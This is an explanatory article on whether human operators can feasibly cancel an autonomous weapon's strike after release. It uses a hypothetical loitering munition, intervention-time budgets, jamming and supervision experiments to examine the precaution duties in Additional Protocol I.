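# Can a human operator halt an autonomous weapon after release? The delay before impact and the feasibility standard in Additional Protocol I

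## What it means to halt an autonomous weapon after release

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Navies have used such weapons since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, and newer kinds fly over land in search of targets. The last human decision may come seconds or hours before the strike. Circumstances can change in that interval, and the law of armed conflict (the rules that limit how parties may fight a war) requires an attacker to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Whether anyone can still do so after launch depends on the weapon, the radio link and the people watching. It is disputed whether the law requires that someone be able to cancel the attack at that stage.

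Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area looking for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Its task is to search farmland for enemy air-defence vehicles for two hours. The farmland is empty at launch, but forty minutes later a civilian lorry shaped much like an air-defence vehicle drives in, and the munition's software mistakes it for one. An operator with a live video feed could stop the strike if the link works and the operator notices the mistake in time. A commander who hears that civilians are on the road could order the munition back. A safeguard inside the munition might call off the dive if its designers anticipated this kind of error. With no link and no such safeguard, nobody can stop the strike.

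Lawyers disagree about what the law requires in that last situation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, set out its position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 paper that it has since updated. The paper argues that the commander must make sure before launch that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. The rules may also require the commander to use a weapon that a person can interrupt, if that is feasible. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects that nobody can finish verifying a target at launch when no particular target yet exists. On his reading, the attacker must still do what is feasible to verify the target while the munition is in the air, but does not have to guarantee being right.

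The munition in the hypothetical lorry case closely resembles one that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) invented for an exercise in January 2024. SIPRI's *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of AWS* (2024) describes a drone that searches 20 square kilometres for up to two hours for tanks and other armoured vehicles, which it recognises by shape, heat and height. It recognises targets with 85% accuracy in open country and clear weather, and 65% in cluttered surroundings. These figures are invented to be plausible, and they do not distinguish between missing a tank and striking a lorry. The drone has not been trained to recognise civilian objects. An operator can supervise it where communication is possible, but it is mainly meant for places where communication is impossible and nobody can intervene, suspend or cancel. The exercise's participants, most of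 them lawyers in the field, reached little agreement on which features or uses of such weapons should be off-limits in all circumstances.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. The definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon that can be halted after release can still be autonomous.

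The ICRC uses much the same definition and explains how such a weapon works. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a stored "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, defines a profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. The lorry is in danger because a profile of this kind describes an outline and a temperature, and the weapon cannot tell from these who is driving or why. In a similar example from the ICRC, a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

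A guided missile may also travel a long way by itself and steer with its own sensors, but it falls outside the definition if a person has already chosen what it will hit. Sari contrasts two weapons that home in on radar emissions. Crews fire the American HARM missile at a particular radar they have already identified, and its seeker only improves the aim. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can be sent to an area without anyone knowing of a radar there. Its operator chooses a category of target, and the Harpy compares each signal it picks up with a library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on one that matches.

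Governments argued for years over how to word a definition of autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the chair of their expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, explained that a weapon that itself selects what to strike within a class of targets still counts as autonomous, according to the United Nations transcript. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later United Nations transcript.

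The same model of weapon could fall inside or outside the definition, depending on its software and instructions. The Israeli SPICE-250 glide bomb, for example, recognises targets with the help of machine learning, but in standard use the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. According to Sari, the manufacturer lets users decide whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack something else, and has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. Mines are also hard to classify. The ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while Sari excludes them because a mine reacts to whatever touches it and does not search for targets.

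### Activation, release and strike

Release is the moment a munition leaves its launcher, aircraft or holder. Activation is the last human act before the weapon can select and strike targets by itself, and it can come before, during or after release. A ship's crew may switch a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends against missiles, into automatic mode long before it fires a round. With a Harpy, launch and activation happen at almost the same time. An operator could also steer a drone by remote control to the edge of a search area and then hand target selection to its software. A strike is one application of force to one target, and a single activation can lead to many strikes.

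The time lag is the interval between the last human decision and the strike. It can be long for a Harpy, for which Sari cites a search time of 2.5 hours. The Phalanx's lag is harder to classify because the weapon may fire within seconds of detecting a missile, but hours after the crew switched it on.

The delay before impact can be measured from activation or from the moment the weapon selects a particular object. Only after that selection can an operator object to a particular strike. The munition over the farmland has been flying for forty minutes when the lorry appears, but those forty minutes don't help the operator recognise the lorry. The time between selection and impact depends on the weapon's design. According to Sari, a Harpy attacks as soon as it confirms a match. A weapon that first sorts and ranks several vehicles will instead track the chosen one for a while before hitting it.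 The intervention window is the part of the time lag in which a command could still prevent the strike. It closes some time before impact because people and radio links both take time to act.

### The person's part after activation

Military writers often classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding and striking a target. A person in the loop approves each strike. A person on the loop watches and can veto strikes. Here, "supervisor" means a person on the loop who is watching an activated weapon and has some means of stopping it. A person out of the loop has no role after activation.

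Amoroso and Tamburrini offered a finer scale in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column below adds what it takes to prevent a strike at each level.

| Level | Division of work | What prevents a strike |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The person does not attack |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | The person chooses none |
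| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | The person withholds approval |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks under a supervisor who can override and abort | The supervisor's command arrives in time |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks on goals that people fixed at planning or activation | Nothing a person does afterwards |

Only L4 and L5 are autonomous weapons in the sense used here. The biggest change on the scale is from L3 to L4, where a strike no longer needs approval and goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. If the radio fails at L3, no approval arrives and the weapon does not strike. At L4, the strike goes ahead if the radio fails or is jammed, or if the supervisor is distracted or slow. An L4 weapon that loses its link is an L5 weapon until the link returns, unless it is designed to stand down when it loses contact. SIPRI's munition is L4 where the radio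 works and L5 where it does not, which is where its makers intended it to be used.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make L1 and L2 the norm and allow L4 for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome. They regard L5 as incompatible with meaningful human control, and they see loitering as a strong reason for more human control because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. The search over the farmland would fail their test even with a working video link. They are proposing rules for a treaty rather than describing existing law.

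The ICRC reports that human operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and that most of these weapons operate only where civilians are absent. The claim about supervision cannot include mines, which the same paper counts as autonomous but which nobody supervises. It also fits gun systems on ships far better than munitions that search for targets, and the ICRC lists loitering munitions among the trends that could erode current practice.

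### Four things called halting

When an official or a manufacturer says that an operator can stop a weapon, they may mean any of four different things, and proving one does not prove the others.

An operator may refuse a strike that the weapon has proposed (L3). This is the easiest way to stop a strike because the operator only has to do nothing, but strictly speaking it does not halt an autonomous weapon.

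Recall means calling off a weapon while it is still searching for a target. The operator needs a working link and a weapon that can fly home, wait over empty ground or disarm itself. A report that refugees are on the road is reason enough to recall the weapon, even if the operator cannot see the lorry it might strike. The operator can do this at any point in the search, so a long loiter helps, but only if someone on the ground is collecting news about the area and passing it on.

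Diverting a weapon that has already begun its dive is much harder. The link has to work at that moment, the operator has to see what the weapon is diving at and recognise the error, and the weapon has to be able to pull up or hit something harmless. Diversion may be the only way to save the lorry's driver, because there may be no sign of an error until the weapon selects the lorry.

A self-deactivating weapon has a built-in feature that makes it harmless after a set time or event, without an operator or a link to one. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops emitting before impact, according to the manufacturer's description that Sari cites. This does little for civilians, since the attack will continue if the radar keeps transmitting, even with a school bus beside it. One variant of SIPRI's munition comes closer to a real safeguard because it deactivates itself if it detects a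 civilian object within 20 metres of a potential target. That would protect a lorry parked next to a tank, but not a lorry that the software has mistaken for a tank, because the software would not register it as a civilian object. The ICRC wants such features as a backup and requires them where a user cannot intervene, but it does not accept that having one is enough to satisfy the duty to take precautions.

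### Two effects of the same delay

The time lag can protect civilians by giving a supervisor a chance to notice a problem and act. It can also endanger them, because the facts behind the original decision may go out of date. For example, a headquarters can move out of a building, which is then no longer a lawful target. The ICRC warns that this risk grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace of change on the ground.

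In the farmland case, the target category is air-defence vehicles, which are military objectives (objects an attacker may lawfully strike) by their nature and will still be so two hours later. But the commander's belief that nothing else of that shape is there becomes less reliable over that time.

A longer search always makes the information behind the attack more outdated, but it gives a supervisor a chance to intervene only if they have a link, fresh information and enough time. If the weapon is out of contact, every extra minute of searching adds risk without giving anyone a chance to stop it. Under good supervision, a longer search may be safer than a short one, at least when the danger becomes apparent early enough for a recall.

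### The treaty and who it binds

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which governs international armed conflicts. A diplomatic conference adopted it on 8 June 1977, it entered into force in December 1978, and by June 2025 it had 175 parties. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take, including the duty to cancel, and Article 58 lists those required of the side under attack. Many of the duties in both articles depend on what is "feasible". The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Israel, where the Harpy comes from, has not signed, and neither have India or Turkey. These states still have the core duties, because some of the Protocol's rules are also customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and binds even those outside the treaty. The ICRC lists the duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an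 unlawful attack among the customary rules, and Sari treats the duty to verify targets as customary too. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that states agree that the law of armed conflict applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) but differ over how it applies and whether it is enough. According to the institute's earlier consultations, many of these differences are old disagreements about the law that autonomous weapons have made more acute.

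## How much time there is to stop a strike

Whether anyone can feasibly cancel a strike depends first on how many seconds remain. A supervisor watching a munition dive has to receive a picture, notice that something is wrong, decide to act and send a command. Then the munition has to turn away or disarm. All of this must fit into the time before impact:

*time left ≥ picture delay + noticing + deciding + command delay + time to divert or disarm*

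The picture delay is the time between an event and the supervisor learning of it. Video takes time to reach the supervisor's screen, so a lorry that appears there came into the camera's view a moment earlier. If the warning comes from another source, such as a soldier's radio report of refugees on the road, the delay can last minutes.

Noticing starts when the sign of trouble reaches the screen and ends when the supervisor realises that something is wrong. Deciding means working out what the object is and whether to abort, and it takes longer if the supervisor has to ask a superior. These two terms are the hardest to estimate because human attention is "neither constant nor consistent" (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC).

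The command delay is the time between the supervisor's decision and the moment the weapon starts to carry it out. Boulanin and colleagues say it can last from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the link and how much data it carries. They add that a longer delay makes the person's control less direct.

The last term is mechanical. A diving drone has to pull up, steer towards empty ground or, if it can do neither, disarm its warhead before impact. A disarmed drone still crashes into whatever is below it, but its warhead doesn't explode.

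### A twenty-second dive

The times in this example are illustrative. A loitering munition begins a 20-second dive at the lorry from the farmland case, and the lorry is in the camera's view from the start. The picture takes 1 second to reach the supervisor, who needs 5 seconds to notice the mistake and 8 more to decide. The command takes 1 second to reach the munition, which needs 2 seconds to pull away. That makes 17 seconds in total, so the munition pulls away 3 seconds before it would have hit the lorry, and the driver survives.

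Those 3 seconds also limit how late a warning can come. If a bus drives up beside a real target 4 seconds into a dive, the supervisor cannot save it, even though the link is working and impact is still 16 seconds away. With this munition, this supervisor can respond in time only to dangers that appear at least 17 seconds before impact.

If the command takes 5 seconds instead of 1, the total rises to 21 seconds, which uses up the margin, and the munition hits the lorry. Near the upper end of the range that Boulanin and colleagues give, the command delay alone would be longer than the dive. The same delay would hardly matter to a commander recalling a munition with an hour of searching left.

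Published speeds suggest that 20 seconds is reasonable for a small, slow drone. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists the Ukrainian Pilum's top speed as 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it covers about 560 metres in 20 seconds. A weapon three times as fast would cover the same distance in under 7 seconds, less time than the example allows for the decision alone.

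Now suppose the same supervisor is responsible for two munitions, and both start to dive at the same moment at different vehicles. Both pictures arrive after 1 second. The supervisor spends 13 seconds on the first munition and sends its abort command at second 14. The supervisor can't turn to the second munition until then, and noticing and deciding take another 13 seconds. The second abort command goes out at second 27 and would take effect at second 30, but the munition hits its target at second 20.

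A single button that aborted both dives would work within the original 17 seconds, but it would also call off the second attack before the supervisor had checked the target, which might have been a real air-defence vehicle. The other remedy is to add people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke of one person per robotic vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer. By that formula, two munitions with one payload each would need five people.

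Some weapons leave no time for a person to do any of this. A Phalanx may fire within seconds of detecting a missile, so the crew doesn't have 13 seconds to notice and decide. It has to exercise control earlier, by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic mode and by keeping other traffic away. According to Boulanin and colleagues, forces operating air-defence systems use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft out of the area while the system is active. This works reasonably well at sea, where there is usually little traffic and radar can detect most of it, but it is much harder on a road through farmland.

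### A long flight does not help without a link

The budget applies only if pictures reach the operator and commands reach the weapon. Without a link, the operator cannot stop the strike, however long the weapon stays in the air. The times below are again illustrative, and the rows for weapons with a link use the 17 seconds from the example.

| Weapon | Time from last human decision to impact | Can a supervisor stop it? |
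|---|---|---|
| Ordinary artillery shell | 40 seconds | No |
| Missile without a link | 10 minutes | No |
| Missile with a link | 10 minutes | Yes, if the danger appears at least 17 seconds before impact |
| Loitering munition without a link | 2 hours | No |
| Loitering munition with a link | 2 hours | Yes, if the danger appears at least 17 seconds before impact |

The time available to stop a strike is calculated the same way for the shell and the missiles, although they are not autonomous weapons. An operator cannot stop a loitering munition that is out of contact, just as a gun crew cannot stop a shell after firing it, but the munition flies for much longer.

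*Precision in the Skies*, a trade press article from DefenseMirror, reports that the Harpy and the newer Harop, two Israeli munitions from the same manufacturer, can both fly for up to nine hours. It describes the Harpy as finding and attacking radars autonomously, and mentions a way to stop the weapon only for the Harop, whose operator can supervise it remotely and abort its mission. The nine-hour figure for the Harpy is hard to reconcile with the search time of 2.5 hours that Sari cites. The two figures may refer to different versions, or one may cover the whole mission and the other only the search.

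The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) describes loitering as giving the person choosing the target time to decide when and what to strike. This benefit depends on a person still making that choice. Forces News' *Loitering Munitions* describes one loitering munition, the British Fire Shadow, which can fly for six hours and has a range of more than 100 kilometres. An operator becomes involved once the munition's sensors or another source has spotted a target.

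Manufacturers advertise a munition's endurance and range but seldom publish the delay on its communications link. Outsiders can therefore estimate fairly well how long it could search, but they can judge much less reliably whether anyone could stop its dive.

### How quickly the facts go out of date

A simple model shows how quickly the information behind a launch decision ages. Suppose the commander knows the area is empty at the moment of decision, and that civilians enter it at random, on average once every four hours. Divide the waiting time into short slices. The chance of an entry in any one slice is small, and the chance of getting through all of them without an entry shrinks exponentially. After a time T it is e^(−T/4h), so the chance that at least one civilian has entered is

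*1 − e^(−T/4h)*

The table applies this to the illustrative flights above and to some published endurance figures.

| Time since the decision | Example | Chance that a civilian has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Artillery shell (illustrative) | 0.3% |
| 10 minutes | Missile (illustrative) | 4% |
| 30 minutes | Pilum's endurance, from the Vertical Flight Society | 12% |
| 2 hours | The search over the farmland (illustrative) | 39% |
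| 2.5 hours | Harpy's search time, from Sari | 46% |
| 6 hours | Fire Shadow's endurance, from Forces News | 78% |
| 9 hours | Harop's endurance, from DefenseMirror | 89% |

The rate of one entry every four hours is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If civilians entered twice as often, the two-hour figure would rise from 39% to 63%. The table also gives the chance that a civilian enters, which is higher than the chance that the weapon strikes one. To be struck, a civilian has to match the target profile or be close to something that does, and many will have driven out again by the time of the strike.

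Real traffic is less regular than the model assumes. A road that is empty at three in the morning may be full at eight. Refugees tend to travel in groups, so a single "entry" might be a convoy of forty people. Fighting also changes how people move. After a first explosion, some will flee across the fields and others will come to help the wounded. A commander who used the average rate from a quiet week would badly underestimate the danger on the day of an evacuation.

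The assumption that the area is empty at the moment of decision may be the most misleading. In practice the commander relies on the last observation, so T should start from then. If the latest image of the farmland is an hour old when a gun crew fires, the chance that someone has entered since is already about 22%, and the shell's 40-second flight adds almost nothing to it.

Supervision can shorten T considerably. If a supervisor has a live picture of the whole area and misses nothing, the only entries that matter are those too late for the 17-second budget, and the chance of an entry in any given 17 seconds is about 0.1%. No real supervisor does that well, and a camera on a munition usually shows only part of the search area. Still, the reduction in T explains why a supervised two-hour search could be far safer than an unsupervised ten-minute one.

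The law sets no numerical limit on how old an assessment may be. Sari notes that earlier SIPRI research left open how long a pre-launch assessment stays valid once the weapon is active. The calculation cannot settle that question, but it suggests that no single time limit would suit both an empty stretch of sea and a road to a border crossing.

### Jamming

Jamming means transmitting radio noise so that a receiver can no longer make out the signal it needs. A weapon that needs approval for each strike cannot attack without a link, so an army that expects jamming has a strong reason to let software select the target and finish the attack. But an abort command also needs a link, so the same jamming prevents the supervisor from stopping the weapon.

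Boulanin and colleagues warned in 2020 that an enemy could make human control impossible. They concluded that users need other limits beforehand, such as a narrow set of target types and a fail-safe mechanism.

By 2025 both armies in the war in Ukraine were routinely jamming drone links, and developers had adapted their drones in response. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the operator keeps control until impact. Others carry software that tracks a target the operator has picked and completes the dive if the link fails. These drones are not autonomous weapons, but nobody can call off their strikes once the link is lost. If the software also chose the target, there would be a further risk that it chose wrongly without anyone seeing the mistake.

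In its position paper, the ICRC says that hacking, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals) and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Even if a link passes every test on a range, a commander may therefore know little about how well it will work over the front.

Jamming can make a strike unstoppable even if it only weakens the link. A poor connection delays pictures and commands, and in the 20-second dive a combined extra delay of 4 seconds is enough to prevent an abort. Video also needs much more capacity than a short abort command, so a supervisor may lose the picture and still be able to recall the munition. The supervisor would then have to choose between giving up an attack that may be lawful and letting it continue without video.

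Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need more supervision when it is armed and searching the target area than on its way there. During the search, however, the weapon is also likely to be far from its operator and close to enemy jammers, which makes it more likely to lose its communications link. Distance and hills can break the link even without jamming, and forces sometimes switch off their own transmitters to avoid revealing their position.

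DefenseMirror calls the Harop resilient against jamming of satellite navigation, which a drone uses to fix its position. An operator's abort command normally arrives by a separate link, so a drone that can hold its course without satellites may still be unable to receive the command.

### Limits that work without a link

A commander who expects to lose contact can still restrict what the weapon may do alone. The simplest restriction is a time limit, after which the munition stops searching. With one entry every four hours, the staleness formula gives a limit of about 12 minutes if the chance of an entry is to stay below 5%. Even that limit would not protect a lorry that arrives in the third minute. A munition built to fly for hours loses most of its usefulness under such a short limit, so commanders will be under pressure to accept a longer one.

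Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destruction and returning to a set area as possible responses when a munition's time runs out. A munition that returns needs enough fuel and working navigation. One that destroys itself may do so above a village, and if its self-destruct mechanism fails, it may leave a live warhead in a field. That risk of a live warhead is one reason the ICRC wants a backup that deactivates the weapon if self-destruction fails.

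An area limit instead reduces how often civilians come near the weapon. The draft text before the CCW expert group in March 2026 would confine these weapons to a defined perimeter, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues. If civilian entries are proportional to area, confining the weapon to a quarter of the farmland would reduce them from one every 4 hours to one every 16. The chance of an entry within two hours would then fall from 39% to about 12%. Entries are rarely exactly proportional to area, though, because civilians follow roads, so excluding three quarters of the fields does little good if the remaining quarter contains the road.

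A perimeter confines the weapon, but civilians can still enter it. It also depends on the weapon's navigation, so an error in position can shift the whole permitted area. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that planners can add schools and hospitals to a list of places the weapon may not strike. Such a list protects buildings whose location was known before launch, but it protects people in vehicles only when they are near one of those buildings.

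The third common restriction is to have the weapon abort whenever it loses its link to the operator. This addresses the danger that a supervised weapon becomes unsupervised. But an enemy who can jam the link can then stop every attack, so the armies that face the most jamming have the strongest reason to switch this feature off.

Brief interruptions are a further difficulty, because radio links often drop out and a munition that aborted each time would seldom complete an attack. Designers can allow a grace period before the abort takes effect, but during that period nobody can stop a strike. With a grace period of 30 seconds, a munition could lose contact, begin its 20-second dive and hit the lorry before the abort took effect. A rule against starting a dive without a live link would prevent this, but designers would still have to decide whether the munition should break off at once if the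 link failed during the dive.

None of these measures helps when a supervisor has a good link but fails to notice the mistake. The weapon receives no message whether the supervisor is inattentive or has looked and is satisfied. Requiring the supervisor to confirm each strike would remove this ambiguity, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous.

The US directive on autonomous weapons contained a broader fallback in its original 2012 version, before the Department of Defense reissued it in 2023. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the fallback was that a weapon unable to complete an engagement as its operator intended should either end the engagement or seek further input before continuing. Seeking input requires a link to the operator. Ending the engagement requires the software to detect that something has gone wrong. It may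 do so when a sensor fails or a target disappears, but it will not in the case of the lorry, where the sensor readings are those of an attack going to plan.

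## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

In the 20-second dive, noticing and deciding took 13 of the 17 seconds, and both figures were assumptions. Experiments can test them only indirectly, because most concern related tasks: redirecting missiles in flight, vetoing a drone's next shot, or deciding whether to trust a computer's identification of an aircraft. They show more about why supervisors miss mistakes than about how many seconds a supervisor needs.

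### Redirecting missiles in flight

The closest match is a series of simulator experiments by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain on the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile. Crews could not redirect older Tomahawks after launch, but the Tactical Tomahawk accepts new coordinates in flight. Cummings and Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. When an urgent target came up, the operator had to pick and redirect a missile that could still reach it, while also answering questions in a chat window. With 16 missiles, performance dropped significantly on three objective measures. In a 2007 review of such experiments, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put one person's limit at twelve.

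Cummings and Guerlain also proposed that performance declines markedly once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. Being idle for a third of a shift lets an operator respond quickly to something unexpected, even though the operator may look underused.

Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* reports that many operators answered every waiting chat question before turning to an urgent missile, even though the experimenters had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last. Cummings counted operators as fixated if they were still answering messages ten seconds after the alert, which is half the duration of the dive over the farmland. These operators had lower overall scores. The correlation was modest (−0.29, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores). The experimenters had not planned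 to study this effect, and the analysis was exploratory.

These operators received an alert when a missile needed redirecting, which gave them a big advantage over the munition's supervisor in the lorry case, who gets no alert. The Tomahawk experiments therefore measure how well people decide and act under load, but measure little of how well they notice that action is needed. However, redirecting a missile is harder than aborting one, because the operator has to find it a new target.

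### How many weapons one person can watch

Cummings's review gives other estimates of how much one person can handle, and *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports another from tests with experienced operators.

| What one person supervised | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Drones whose technical health the operator monitored | 15 |
| Cruise missiles that flew themselves and sometimes needed a new target | 12 |
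| Munitions that found targets and divided up the attacks themselves | 8 |
| Strike drones attacking air defences | 5 |

The number of aircraft or munitions one person can supervise depends mostly on how much that person has to do. The figure of 15 aircraft covers only checking that they are working properly, so the researchers studied mission and sensor management separately. The search munitions are the most similar to the weapon over the farmland, but the estimate that one person could supervise eight of them assumed automation that was not yet operational in 2007.

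All four numbers concern keeping a mission going. A person who had to check each dive for mistakes would reach a limit much sooner, because at 13 seconds a dive, two simultaneous dives were too many.

Researchers have since tested supervision of much larger groups of machines. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes field exercises at US Army urban training sites, where a team funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA measured the workload of one commander running a mixed swarm of robots. A tolerable workload does not guarantee that the commander will notice a wrong target.

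### Approving each shot or vetoing it

Cummings and Mitchell tested a timed veto in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve people, including students, officer cadets and serving military personnel, each ran four simulated drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs) on a mission against air defences. Nine of them had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, three using a text table, three a graphic timeline, and three a timeline that also warned of busy periods ahead. For the other three, the software armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it, and a box displayed each action up to 30 seconds beforehand. Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had about half that time, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues.

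Every participant did an easy half-hour session and a hard one with more unplanned events. In both, chat messages announced that certain targets were no longer to be attacked. Altogether, participants struck one of these withdrawn targets in the easy sessions and seven in the hard ones, a statistically significant difference. Each person nominally had two chances to make this error in the easy session and three in the hard one, so the error rate rose from about 4% to about 19%. These rates are approximate because the actual number of chances depended on where each person had sent the drones.

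Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) reported on the same experiment at greater length in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. They found that the veto group performed best on several measures but destroyed more friendly targets than the other groups. Cummings and Mitchell suspected complacency, because the veto group had more time to watch the screens and answered questions about the current situation somewhat better than the others, yet failed to veto wrong shots.

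That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only three people, and the difference in mistaken strikes between groups was not significant. The people with the text table also made more of these errors than the two groups with timelines, and complacency about automatic firing cannot explain their mistakes because they fired every weapon by hand.

Other comparisons are mixed too. In work by Ruff and colleagues, which the 2007 review summarises, operators controlled up to four drones. They had better awareness, better performance and more trust when they had to approve each action than when they could veto it, but Cummings and Mitchell note that a later study by the same group found no difference.

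In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, also in the review, operators accepted or rejected plans that software proposed for combat drones. Because the plans were usually right, operators began accepting them automatically, and they killed more non-targets. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a similar point from the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes is exercising little, if any, judgment.

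### Believing the computer

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. People with this bias may favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults from nine countries for automation bias. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch answers. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most.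 Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

However, the participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures with no time limit, barely better than tossing a coin, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The rates also count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, which makes them a better measure of deference than of error.

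The most useful recent evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 officer cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the civilians. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

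Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably much too high. If it were right, undue distrust would be a far bigger problem than undue trust. For the cadets, the figure is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44% of them with an AI adviser). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, when keeping that answer did not mean rejecting advice.

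Both experiments test whether people follow bad advice. The supervisor in the lorry case is more likely to make an error of omission, doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such errors. The participants also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a supervisor who first sees the lorry as the software's chosen target will probably find it harder to form an independent view.

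### Long watches

Attention fades even when the task is simple. In a classic 1948 study, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. The lorry in the farmland example appears after forty minutes, when Mackworth's servicemen were already missing more jumps.

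Mackworth's clock task is closer than most drone simulations to supervising a munition during a quiet search, because almost nothing happens and the signal is easy to see for anyone watching. But the clock's pointer made a double jump every few minutes, while a munition's supervisor might wait through many flights for a single mistaken dive.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The evidence most clearly supports reducing the load on each supervisor. Tomahawk operators performed worse when they had 16 missiles to supervise, and strikes on withdrawn targets became more common when Cummings and Mitchell added unplanned events.

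Overloaded operators may also reduce their own workload. One of Cummings and Mitchell's participants concentrated on two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four at once, missed six targets, and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. Ignoring half the drones worked better in that simulation, where neglect mostly meant missed deadlines, but it would be dangerous with autonomous weapons because an unwatched weapon can still strike.

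Training looks promising, but the West Point experiment did not test it directly, because people were not randomly assigned to become cadets. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to be male and to study technical subjects, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Only 45% of those invited completed it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

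Information about a system's reliability can change how people use it. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds with a tested adviser and 4.6% with an untested one, while civilians' rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets trust advisers when trust is justified. But the label did not predict accuracy in the experiment, because both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random. Any weapon that reaches the front will have passed its tests, so such a label could make a well-trained supervisor slower to veto.

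Alerts have helped in some experiments and done harm in others. Dixon and colleagues, whose work the 2007 review covers, found that sound alerts improved performance on the tasks they related to but not on others. Such an alert helps only with dangers that its designers foresaw. In the hard sessions of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the group that was warned of busy periods scored significantly lower than the other three. Its members spent their time requesting delays to relieve future bottlenecks, and treated a forecast for 15 minutes ahead as if it were as reliable as one for the next five.

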